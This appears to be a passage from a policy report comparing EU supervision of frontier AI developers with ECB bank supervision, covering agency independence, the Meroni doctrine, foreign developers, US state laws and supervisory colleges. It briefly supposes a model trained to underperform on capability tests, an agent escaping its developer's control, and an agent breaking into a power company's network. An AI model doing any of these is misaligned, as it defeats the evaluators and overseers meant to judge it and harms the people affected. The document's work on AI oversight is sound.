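The treaties require the Commission to be independent of national governments, but the European Parliament can vote it out of office. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and its staff answer to a commissioner, as they would in any other department. Developers pay no fee for supervision under the AI Act, so the Office also depends on the Commission for its budget.

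de Streel and Meyers (2025), in *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describe how the Commission's roles conflict. It may hesitate to enforce the rules against a country whose vote it needs for a new law. It also evaluates laws that it proposed itself, and it conducts foreign policy while regulating foreign companies. EU law often requires national regulators to be independent of politicians, but it does not protect the Commission's own regulatory work in the same way.

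Politics appears to have influenced enforcement. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites reports that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. The decisions fell under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition between digital platforms. In early 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly ordered the delay of a fine on Google that officials had already prepared.

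Mario Mariniello is more cautious in Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) and finds no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced its digital laws incorrectly. But such evidence would be hard to find, because a case the Commission never opens leaves few traces. Mariniello also sees the opposite danger, that the Commission might treat foreign companies too harshly in the hope of making Europe less dependent on them.

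One clear advantage of being part of the Commission is that AI Office staff who discover a dangerous practice the Act does not cover can tell the colleagues who draft amendments. Mariniello thinks a separate agency would have less influence over new laws, and that influence can matter more than any single case.

### The enforcement game

Mariniello uses a simple game to show how a trade threat could stop enforcement. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US decides whether to respond with a tariff. Enforcement brings the EU a benefit *B* and costs the US a smaller amount *L*. A trade war costs the EU *D*(EU), which is more than *B*, and costs the US *D*(US).

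Each cell in the table shows the EU's payoff first. The numbers in brackets are examples that assume *B* = 5, *L* = 3, *D*(EU) = 8 and *D*(US) = 6.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | *B* − *D*(EU), −*L* − *D*(US) (−3, −9) | *B*, −*L* (5, −3) |
| EU does not enforce | −*D*(EU), −*D*(US) (−8, −6) | 0, 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing its rules whether or not the US imposes a tariff, because 5 is better than 0 and −3 is better than −8. The US always does better without a tariff. The EU therefore enforces its rules, and the US accepts this without imposing a tariff.

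If the US convinces the EU that it will answer any enforcement with a tariff, even one that also hurts the US, the EU expects −3 from enforcing and 0 from not enforcing, so it stops enforcing.

An independent agency would take this choice away from the Commission, a strategy Mariniello called "burning the bridge" in Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). The agency would enforce the rules whether or not the US imposed a tariff, which leaves only the top row of the table. The US would then get −3 without a tariff and −9 with one, so Mariniello expects it to stop retaliating in the long run.

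The strategy fails if the US retaliates anyway. The EU would then be stuck at −3, which is worse than giving in. With these numbers, an agency is a better bet than giving in only if the chance of retaliation is below:

*B* / *D*(EU) = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

A government might also retaliate for reasons the game does not include, such as pleasing its own voters. Mariniello expects threats to continue, and mentions that the US State Department threatened the UK in January 2026 after Ofcom, an independent regulator, began investigating the platform X. The EU could also still make other concessions. The US could demand a weaker AI Act instead of lenient enforcement, and no agency could stop lawmakers from agreeing.

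Research on agencies moderately supports independence. Mariniello cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries, which found that more formally independent authorities had better reputations for the quality of their work. Other studies found that the benefit disappears when a government keeps control in practice.

### What the EU may delegate to an agency

The Meroni doctrine limits which of the Commission's powers the EU can transfer to a new agency. It comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged charges under a scrap-metal scheme that the Commission's predecessor had left two outside bodies to run. The Court of Justice ruled in Meroni's favour. It held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because the treaties give responsibility for policy to particular institutions.

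The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's agency for financial markets, had gained the power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The UK argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only when a threat to markets or financial stability crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. Judges could check whether those conditions were met. An agency can therefore use some judgment if the law defines when and how it may do so.

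CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) also cites as encouraging a 2024 judgment on the sale of Banco Popular. The Court said that an agency may make decisions about individual firms as long as the law precisely defines its powers. But the case also shows the limit of this freedom, because the Single Resolution Board's plan to sell the bank took effect only after the Commission had endorsed it.

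The table applies these rulings to AI supervision. It builds on Mariniello's distinction between technical and discretionary powers, but the entry on recalls is an inference.

| Decision | Could an agency take it? |
|---|---|
| Demand documents or test a model | Yes |
| Fine a developer for a proven breach | Yes, if the law sets clear criteria for the amount |
| Judge whether a developer has reduced a systemic risk enough | Only with much clearer standards than exist today |
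| Designate a model as posing systemic risk | Better left to the Commission |
| Recall a widely used model | Doubtful, since it means weighing safety against economic harm |

Mariniello considers the AI Act fairly safe under the Meroni doctrine because it resembles product safety law and leaves the enforcer little discretion. The enforcer does have little discretion in applying the duty to keep documents, but it has much more in applying the duty to reduce systemic risks, which have no agreed measure.

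The more discretion officials need as the technology changes, the harder it is to give their job to an agency. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agency to supervise AI as the ECB supervises banks. The ECB avoids it because the treaty itself provides for its supervisory role.

### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

EU lawmakers have already copied much of the ECB model for anti-money-laundering supervision. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which they established in June 2024, will use joint supervisory teams to directly supervise 40 complex cross-border financial groups. A chair and five full-time independent members will decide on sanctions, and the Council can remove the chair only on narrow grounds similar to those at the ECB. The firms will pay fees based on their size and risk, and can appeal to the EU courts.

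AMLA chooses firms more for their money-laundering risk than for their size. This makes it a better precedent for AI in one respect, since a small developer can also produce a dangerous model. AMLA is also a cheaper precedent. Mariniello expects it to have slightly more than 400 staff, half of them in direct supervision. That is about five per group, before counting national officials, compared with roughly 18 per significant bank.

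AMLA rests on Article 114, which allows laws that harmonise national rules for the single market. No treaty article mentions AMLA itself, and Zenner and Koomen acknowledge doubts about using Article 114 for a permanent supervisor that can fine companies. AMLA needs about four years from its foundation to become fully operational. Its creation shows that lawmakers are willing to copy the bank supervision model, but it has no record yet from which to judge the results.

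### Three plans for digital enforcement

CERRE's plan is the closest to European bank supervision. In November 2025, de Streel and Meyers proposed a European Digital Agency to take over the Commission's direct enforcement of digital laws, such as those on digital markets and online platforms. In June 2026, CERRE added the AI Act and renamed the body the European Digital Enforcement Agency. Zenner and Koomen describe the plan as modelled on the SSM, but CERRE calls the SSM only "a possible source of inspiration".

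The agency would still closely resemble the SSM. It would deal with the largest firms and leave smaller ones to national regulators, and a small executive board would work alongside a board of national regulators. CERRE also recognises the SSM's weaknesses, including persistent differences in supervisory culture between countries.

CERRE wants a stakeholders' committee that includes the regulated firms, a body with no equivalent in the ECB's governance. CERRE's members include national regulators as well as companies that the agency would supervise. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the June paper, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its content. Such companies would not obviously benefit from an agency that could fine them, but their link to CERRE is a good reason to examine the committee's role closely.

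Zenner and Koomen prefer to proceed in stages. From 2027, existing regulators would share information in a joint forum. During its 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would then turn an agency that manages health and digital funding into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The agency would enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and the laws on platforms, and would handle some data protection cases. The Commission would still decide which firms and models the rules cover. Treaty change would come last.

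They present the conversion as a way to avoid both a new agency and a separate legislative proposal, but they also say it needs a founding law and amendments to each digital law involved. Starting from an existing agency would therefore reduce the work of setting up offices and administration more than it would reduce political argument. They plan about 140 staff for 10 to 14 companies in AI and data, copying AMLA's ratio of ten staff per firm. If only half of the 140 supervised directly, as at AMLA, the agency would still have about twice as many people on this work as the AI Office's evaluation unit had in August 2026.

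In 2025 Mariniello argued for a single authority for all the main digital laws, but the 2026 paper narrows this to the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. That law attracts the most political pressure because it affects free speech, and its obligations are unlikely to change soon. The Digital Markets Act overlaps too much with the Commission's competition work to be separated from it.

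Mariniello objects that the AI Act is not yet stable. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added rules for them only after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission then proposed amendments in November 2025, before the whole Act was in force. While the law keeps changing, the Commission needs people with enforcement experience to help rewrite it.

Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant rules will have been in force for two years by 2028. This reply answers only part of the objection, since the dispute over models that developers use internally may well lead to further amendments. But political pressure over AI has probably grown since Mariniello wrote in March 2026, because the Commission is now considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for an AI agency is therefore stronger than it was, though still weaker than the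 case for an online platforms agency.

### Protections available without treaty change

| Protection | ECB | AI Office | What it would take for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from other policies | Rules on staff and information | No comparable barrier from trade policy | A Commission decision |
| Secure leadership | Single five-year term | Commission official | New legislation for full protection |
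| Own income | Fees from banks | Commission budget | An amendment to the AI Act |
| Independence from politicians | Written into the treaty | None from commissioners | A law creating an agency |
| Wide discretion | Treaty basis | Yes, as part of the Commission | Treaty change for an agency |

The Commission could start with its own rules. It could bar trade officials from AI Office case files unless a senior official approved access in writing, much as the ECB restricts access between its two functions. It could also adapt the ECB's decision procedure, so that a draft from the AI Office would take effect unless commissioners objected within ten working days. They would have to publish their reasons for objecting. The commissioners would remain legally responsible, but they could no longer stop a case quietly. A later Commission could abolish these rules, but doing so would attract attention.

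Fees would require an amendment to the AI Act. If the Office had 160 supervisory staff, each at a total cost of €200,000 a year, it would need €32 million annually, or an average of €6.4 million from each of five developers. The EU's platform law already charges a fee, but caps it at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A fee based on turnover would suit AI better, because some developers spend more than they earn. The amendment would also have to reserve the money for supervision, or the Commission could cut the Office's other funding by the same amount.

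An agency set up under Article 114 could have fixed terms for its leaders, its own income and the power to impose fines, but it would still be less secure than the ECB. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could change the agency's founding law, whereas changing the ECB's supervisory tasks requires the agreement of every government. Only a treaty amendment, which all 27 countries would have to agree to and ratify, could give the agency the ECB's level of protection.

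Internal separation and fees are therefore the best first steps, because they would help whether or not an agency follows. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and the need for an agency by August 2029. If lawmakers waited for the second review, and the agency then took three or four years to set up, it could not start work before 2032. The Commission would also be judging whether to give up its own powers. CERRE suggests that the European Court of Auditors, which would have less at stake than the Commission, could regularly review the EU's digital laws.

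## Supervising firms based abroad

When a bank has its headquarters in the euro area, the ECB supervises the whole group, including subsidiaries on other continents. Santander, for example, answers to the ECB for its business in Brazil as well as in Spain. The AI Office can get a similarly complete view of a European developer such as Mistral. But most of the frontier developers it supervises are based in the United States or China, where they train their models and decide when to release them.

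The AI Office and bank supervisors both find it difficult to oversee firms based abroad. When a foreign bank opens in Europe, supervisors share information with the authority in its home country and require the bank to keep capital, managers and risk controls in the EU. The AI Office has fewer partner authorities abroad, and the developers it supervises need almost no staff in Europe.

### Home and host supervisors

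A banking group's home supervisor, the authority in the country where the group has its head office, oversees the whole group. A host supervisor oversees the part of the group in its own country. It has more power over a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital, directors and licence, than over a branch, which is only an office of the foreign bank.

The authorities that oversee the same bank meet in a standing group called a college of supervisors, which agrees a joint work programme and coordinates decisions. The ECB organises the college when it is the home supervisor, and can join as a host when another EU authority leads. Supervisors from outside the EU can join an ECB college only if the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, finds that their secrecy laws match the EU's. The ECB also signs information-sharing agreements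 with other authorities, most recently Argentina's central bank, and talks regularly with the US Federal Reserve and the UK's bank supervisor.

Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues final draft RTS to strengthen supervisory cooperation* (2026) describes new standards for supervisory colleges that cover the EU branches of foreign banks, so the EU is still filling gaps in this system.

A college of supervisors works badly if no member can see the whole firm. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its holding company in Luxembourg and its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran it from London for most of its existence. Supervisors from several countries began meeting as a college in 1988, but none was responsible for the whole group, and the bank hid enormous losses until regulators closed it in July 1991. A year later the Basel Committee agreed that a capable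 home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole. If a bank had no such supervisor, a host country could restrict it or keep it out.

### An EU parent company for large foreign groups

A large non-EU group may own several EU banks that have no common parent in the EU, so each host supervisor oversees only part of the group. EU law therefore requires such a group to put its EU banks under a single EU parent company once its assets in the EU reach €40 billion. This total includes the assets of its EU branches, according to EBA's *Threshold monitoring of intermediate parent undertakings*.

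Suppose an American group has a German subsidiary with €22 billion of assets, an Irish one with €12 billion and a Paris branch with €8 billion. The total is €42 billion, so the group needs an EU parent for the two subsidiaries. The branch counts towards the threshold but remains part of the American bank.

The duty to set up an EU parent affects very few groups. Mondo Visione's *The EBA Updates List Of Third-Country Groups And Branches* counts 445 foreign groups from 50 countries in 2025 and reports that ten of the groups had set up an EU parent. For each of those ten, one supervisor can see all the EU subsidiaries together, but it still depends on the home supervisor for information about the head office.

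### Why the ECB refused "empty shells"

Brexit raised the question of how much of a foreign bank must be in the EU. Banks in London lost their automatic right to serve EU customers when the UK left the single market on 1 January 2021. Several moved business to subsidiaries in the euro area, but many wanted to leave their traders and risk managers in London.

They could do this with back-to-back trades. For example, a German pension fund might sign an interest-rate contract with a bank's Frankfurt subsidiary, which immediately signs the opposite contract with its parent in London. If rates move and the subsidiary owes the fund €30 million, the parent owes the subsidiary €30 million. The subsidiary seems to carry no market risk and needs hardly any traders.

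But if the parent fails, the subsidiary still owes the fund €30 million, may never receive the matching payment, and has no traders of its own to replace the lost protection. In *The desks mapping review*, Enria (2022), then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave this as the main reason for refusing such "empty shells". He added that each country's authorities tend to hold on to a bank's money during a crisis, so a subsidiary cannot count on help from abroad. Even in normal times, distant risk managers make it harder to see who decides what.

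### The review of trading desks

The ECB set out its expectations in 2018, but the incoming banks made too little progress. In spring 2020, the ECB began examining the banks' trading desks one by one. A desk is a team that trades one kind of product. The first phase covered 264 desks at seven banks. About 70% of the desks booked trades back to back, and about 20% were split desks, where a local team handled part of the risk and the main desk remained abroad.

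The ECB let banks keep some traders where they were. It ranked desks by risk, income, and the value and number of their trades, and found 56 important enough to need action. Enria accepted that banks could manage some foreign-exchange and complex products better in one place.

The ECB could require important desks to have a local head whose pay depended on the EU subsidiary's results, enough senior traders, strict controls on trades booked from abroad and less reliance on hedging with the parent. The ECB's *Post-Brexit stocktake and the way forward* (2023) reported that banks should run 14 desks fully from the EU and needed much stronger local teams for 42 others. The number of traders would rise by about three-quarters, from 174 to 306. In November 2023 banks were still commenting on the draft decisions, and they would have up to 18 months to comply with the final ones.

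This was slow, taking more than three years from the start of the review. The results are also counts of desks and traders, which are easier to measure than safety. The real test would be whether an EU subsidiary could wind down its trades after its parent failed. Even so, the ECB got global banks to change how they organised their business without asking them to move all of it. The ECB says some now hire in Europe for commercial reasons.

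### What the AI Act asks of foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must first appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative based in the EU. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

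| | Large foreign bank | Foreign AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the market | Licence for an EU subsidiary | No licence, but duties under the Act |
| Presence in the EU | A company with its own capital and directors | A representative, which could be an outside firm |
| Staff in the EU | Senior managers and traders for important desks | None beyond the representative |
| Target of a fine | Usually the EU subsidiary | The developer abroad |
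| Link to the home authority | Colleges and agreements | No standing body |

A representative alone would be an empty shell by the ECB's standards. It holds documents about decisions that other people made in San Francisco, and it may have no engineer who can explain them. Its duty to resign is useful as a warning, but a representative that depends on the developer for its fees has a reason not to resign. The fines in Article 101 apply to the developer, not the representative.

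The AI Office's main leverage over a foreign developer is access to the EU market. A developer with €20 billion of turnover, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €600 million, but leaving the EU would cost it €4 billion of sales a year. It therefore has a strong reason to answer the AI Office's questions. That reason is weaker for a company with few European customers, and it disappears if the company leaves. The AI Office would then lose its source of information, while the company's model could still harm Europeans from abroad.

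### When the home government blocks access

A developer may also be unable to cooperate. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic and blocked foreign nationals from using its best models. The company temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, adds that Anthropic thought the measure was excessive given the safety issues officials had found.

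Most AI Office evaluators are foreign nationals under US law. If similar controls applied to them, a developer might break US law by giving them access to a model under Article 92, or face an EU fine for refusing. Nobody has reported such a conflict. Bank supervisors try to settle such conflicts in advance through agreements with home authorities, and the ECB consulted foreign supervisors throughout its review of trading desks.

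### Would staff in Europe help?

Local capital and traders allow a bank's European subsidiary to keep operating, or to close in good order, without its parent, which protects its European creditors. An AI model can't be split between parent and subsidiary in this way. The European service runs on a copy of the same weights, so if training has given the model a dangerous ability, the European copy has it too, and a team in Dublin can't remove it.

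Local staff would help with some tasks. The AI Office could adapt the ECB's review of trading desks by listing what each developer does and where, then assessing whether Europe needs its own team. The answers below are inferences from the banking case.

| Work | Usefulness of an EU team |
|---|---|
| Training and safety research | Low, because the main decisions would still come from head office |
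| Decisions to release a model | Moderate, if an EU executive could delay the European release |
| Watching for misuse by EU customers | High, since staff could act on local warnings at once |
| Responding to incidents | High, if staff could switch off the European service without asking head office |
| Answering the AI Office | High, if the team included engineers with access to internal records |

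The European safety officer in the second row would need independence from the parent company. The ECB demanded that a desk head's pay depend on the EU subsidiary's results so that the parent's interests would not decide everything. An AI company could similarly promise not to dismiss the officer or cut their pay for delaying a release.

None of this would have stopped the July 2026 incident, which began in OpenAI's own tests and involved no European customer or office. A local presence helps most with products on sale in the EU, and hardly at all with models a developer has never placed on the EU market.

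The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires more of some foreign technology companies than the AI Act does. Banks may use a critical technology provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated as critical. Officials can also inspect the provider's premises abroad if the provider agrees and the foreign authority does not object. The ECB reports that 19 providers fall under this oversight and that it has lent 21 experts to the teams examining them. Officials can make recommendations to a provider but cannot order it to change.

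A similar rule for frontier developers would cost them little, since several already have large European offices. It would give the AI Office a company to supervise whose staff and assets are within reach of EU courts. It would also give the Office a legal way to visit the laboratories where the models are made, though those visits would still depend on American consent.

### State laws in California and New York

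The AI Office would depend less on its own visits if a capable authority supervised developers in their home country. In the United States, the closest equivalent is a set of state laws.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they apply it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The EU's AI Act does not clearly require such summaries.

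Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation, so a large developer has more to fear from a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported (*California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, so the office's staff will have colleagues who already know how to question a firm about its controls.

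Neither law gives the state a general right to test a model or stop its release. Both rely mostly on what developers write and penalize false statements, so they are closer to the disclosure rules for listed companies than to bank supervision.

### A FINRA for AI

At the federal level, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped draw up a plan in July 2026 for an independent body to vet AI models. The body would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. The AI body would also report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, the proposal left open how the body would test models and who would fund it.

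Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed version the same month, titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry so that it can afford good staff and enough computing power. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

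The body Hassabis proposes would choose a set of capability tests and count any model that exceeded certain scores as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. This avoids relying on a compute threshold, which would become outdated, though a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before release in the US market. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, and it could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

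A compulsory test before release would go further than the AI Act, but the plan covers less of the company than bank supervision does. The body would examine models about to go on sale, whereas bank supervisors also look at how a firm is run between product launches.

The FINRA model may face legal challenges. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, who thinks existing government bodies are poorly suited to detecting AI risks but asks whether the US constitution allows this kind of delegation. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body would probably also need a federal agency to confirm its most serious decisions, and that agency would need staff who could judge them.

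### From a federal plan to a private one

By autumn the White House preferred to let companies take the lead. In late September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed on an accord covering internal security, independent evaluations and oversight by company boards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this body too would copy FINRA.

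A voluntary copy of FINRA for AI developers would lack the features that give FINRA its authority. Most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, and the SEC can overrule it. A developer could leave a voluntary body after an unwelcome finding. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that FINRA also has thousands of members, and that some of its directors represent the public. Six companies that judge their own safety standards would not earn the same trust. Nguyen would add members from finance, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups.

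A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts its deadline in early 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided cabinet, in which Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while others fear that it would slow American companies. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, suggested that it might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

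The US government already examines models without a new law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put their top models through voluntary reviews run by the Commerce Department. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, officials reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers in August but did not publish it. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. As of December 2026, the United States therefore has officials who know a good deal about frontier models, but no federal supervisor with clear legal duties whom the AI Office could contact.

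### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on common principles first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's proposal of 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

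The compact could make a college easier to form if governments agreed on what counts as an incident and whom to tell. But it would not supervise anyone, and its final text may be vague because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles, so the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, still relies mainly on developers' cooperation.

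### Could AI supervisors form a college?

A college for each leading developer could bring together the AI Office, the UK institute and the Commerce Department's reviewers. For OpenAI or Anthropic, it might also include California. Members would compare test results and incidents, and agree which of them asks the company about each issue.

American resistance to international rules is less of an obstacle to a supervisory college than it seems. In 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, but a college makes no rules and takes no decisions away from its members. The Federal Reserve cooperates with the ECB without giving up any power over American banks. The AI institutes of several countries, including the US and the UK, have also tested models jointly with the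 AI Office since 2024, though mostly to improve their methods.

Rivalry between governments is harder to overcome. Bank supervisors share an interest in keeping a bank stable, because its failure would hurt them all. But governments also see frontier models as weapons and as a source of economic strength. If American officials learned that a model could break into foreign computer networks, their intelligence agencies might not want Europe to know. Cooperation would be even harder in a supervisory college that included Chinese authorities, so the AI Office will probably have to supervise Chinese developers mostly alone. Governments' interests are closer on some of the most serious accidents. No government gains from an agent that escapes its developer's control, so such incidents are the best subject for cooperation to begin with.

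Despite secrecy laws, Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities if they have an agreement that adequately protects it. The Commerce Department might qualify. A standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not, since it is hardly a regulatory authority. The choice in Washington between a federal body and a private one therefore affects European supervision, because a private body could leave the Commission without an official partner for the information it needs.

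Developers can reduce the secrecy problem by agreeing that their supervisors may share what they submit, and this would also save developers work. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that an agent has broken into a power company's network, and this meets every definition of a reportable incident. The developer would have to report it to New York by 4 March, to the AI Office by 6 March under the code of practice, and to California by 16 March. With a common form, it could send all three the same report on 4 March, and the UK institute could receive a copy.

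That college would be modest, and it could fail as the one for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International did if every member assumed that another was watching the whole company. Until the United States has a proper home supervisor, the AI Office could sensibly follow the approach in the 1992 Basel standard. It can cooperate with whoever is willing, but demand more evidence directly from a foreign developer than it would if it could rely on a capable home supervisor.
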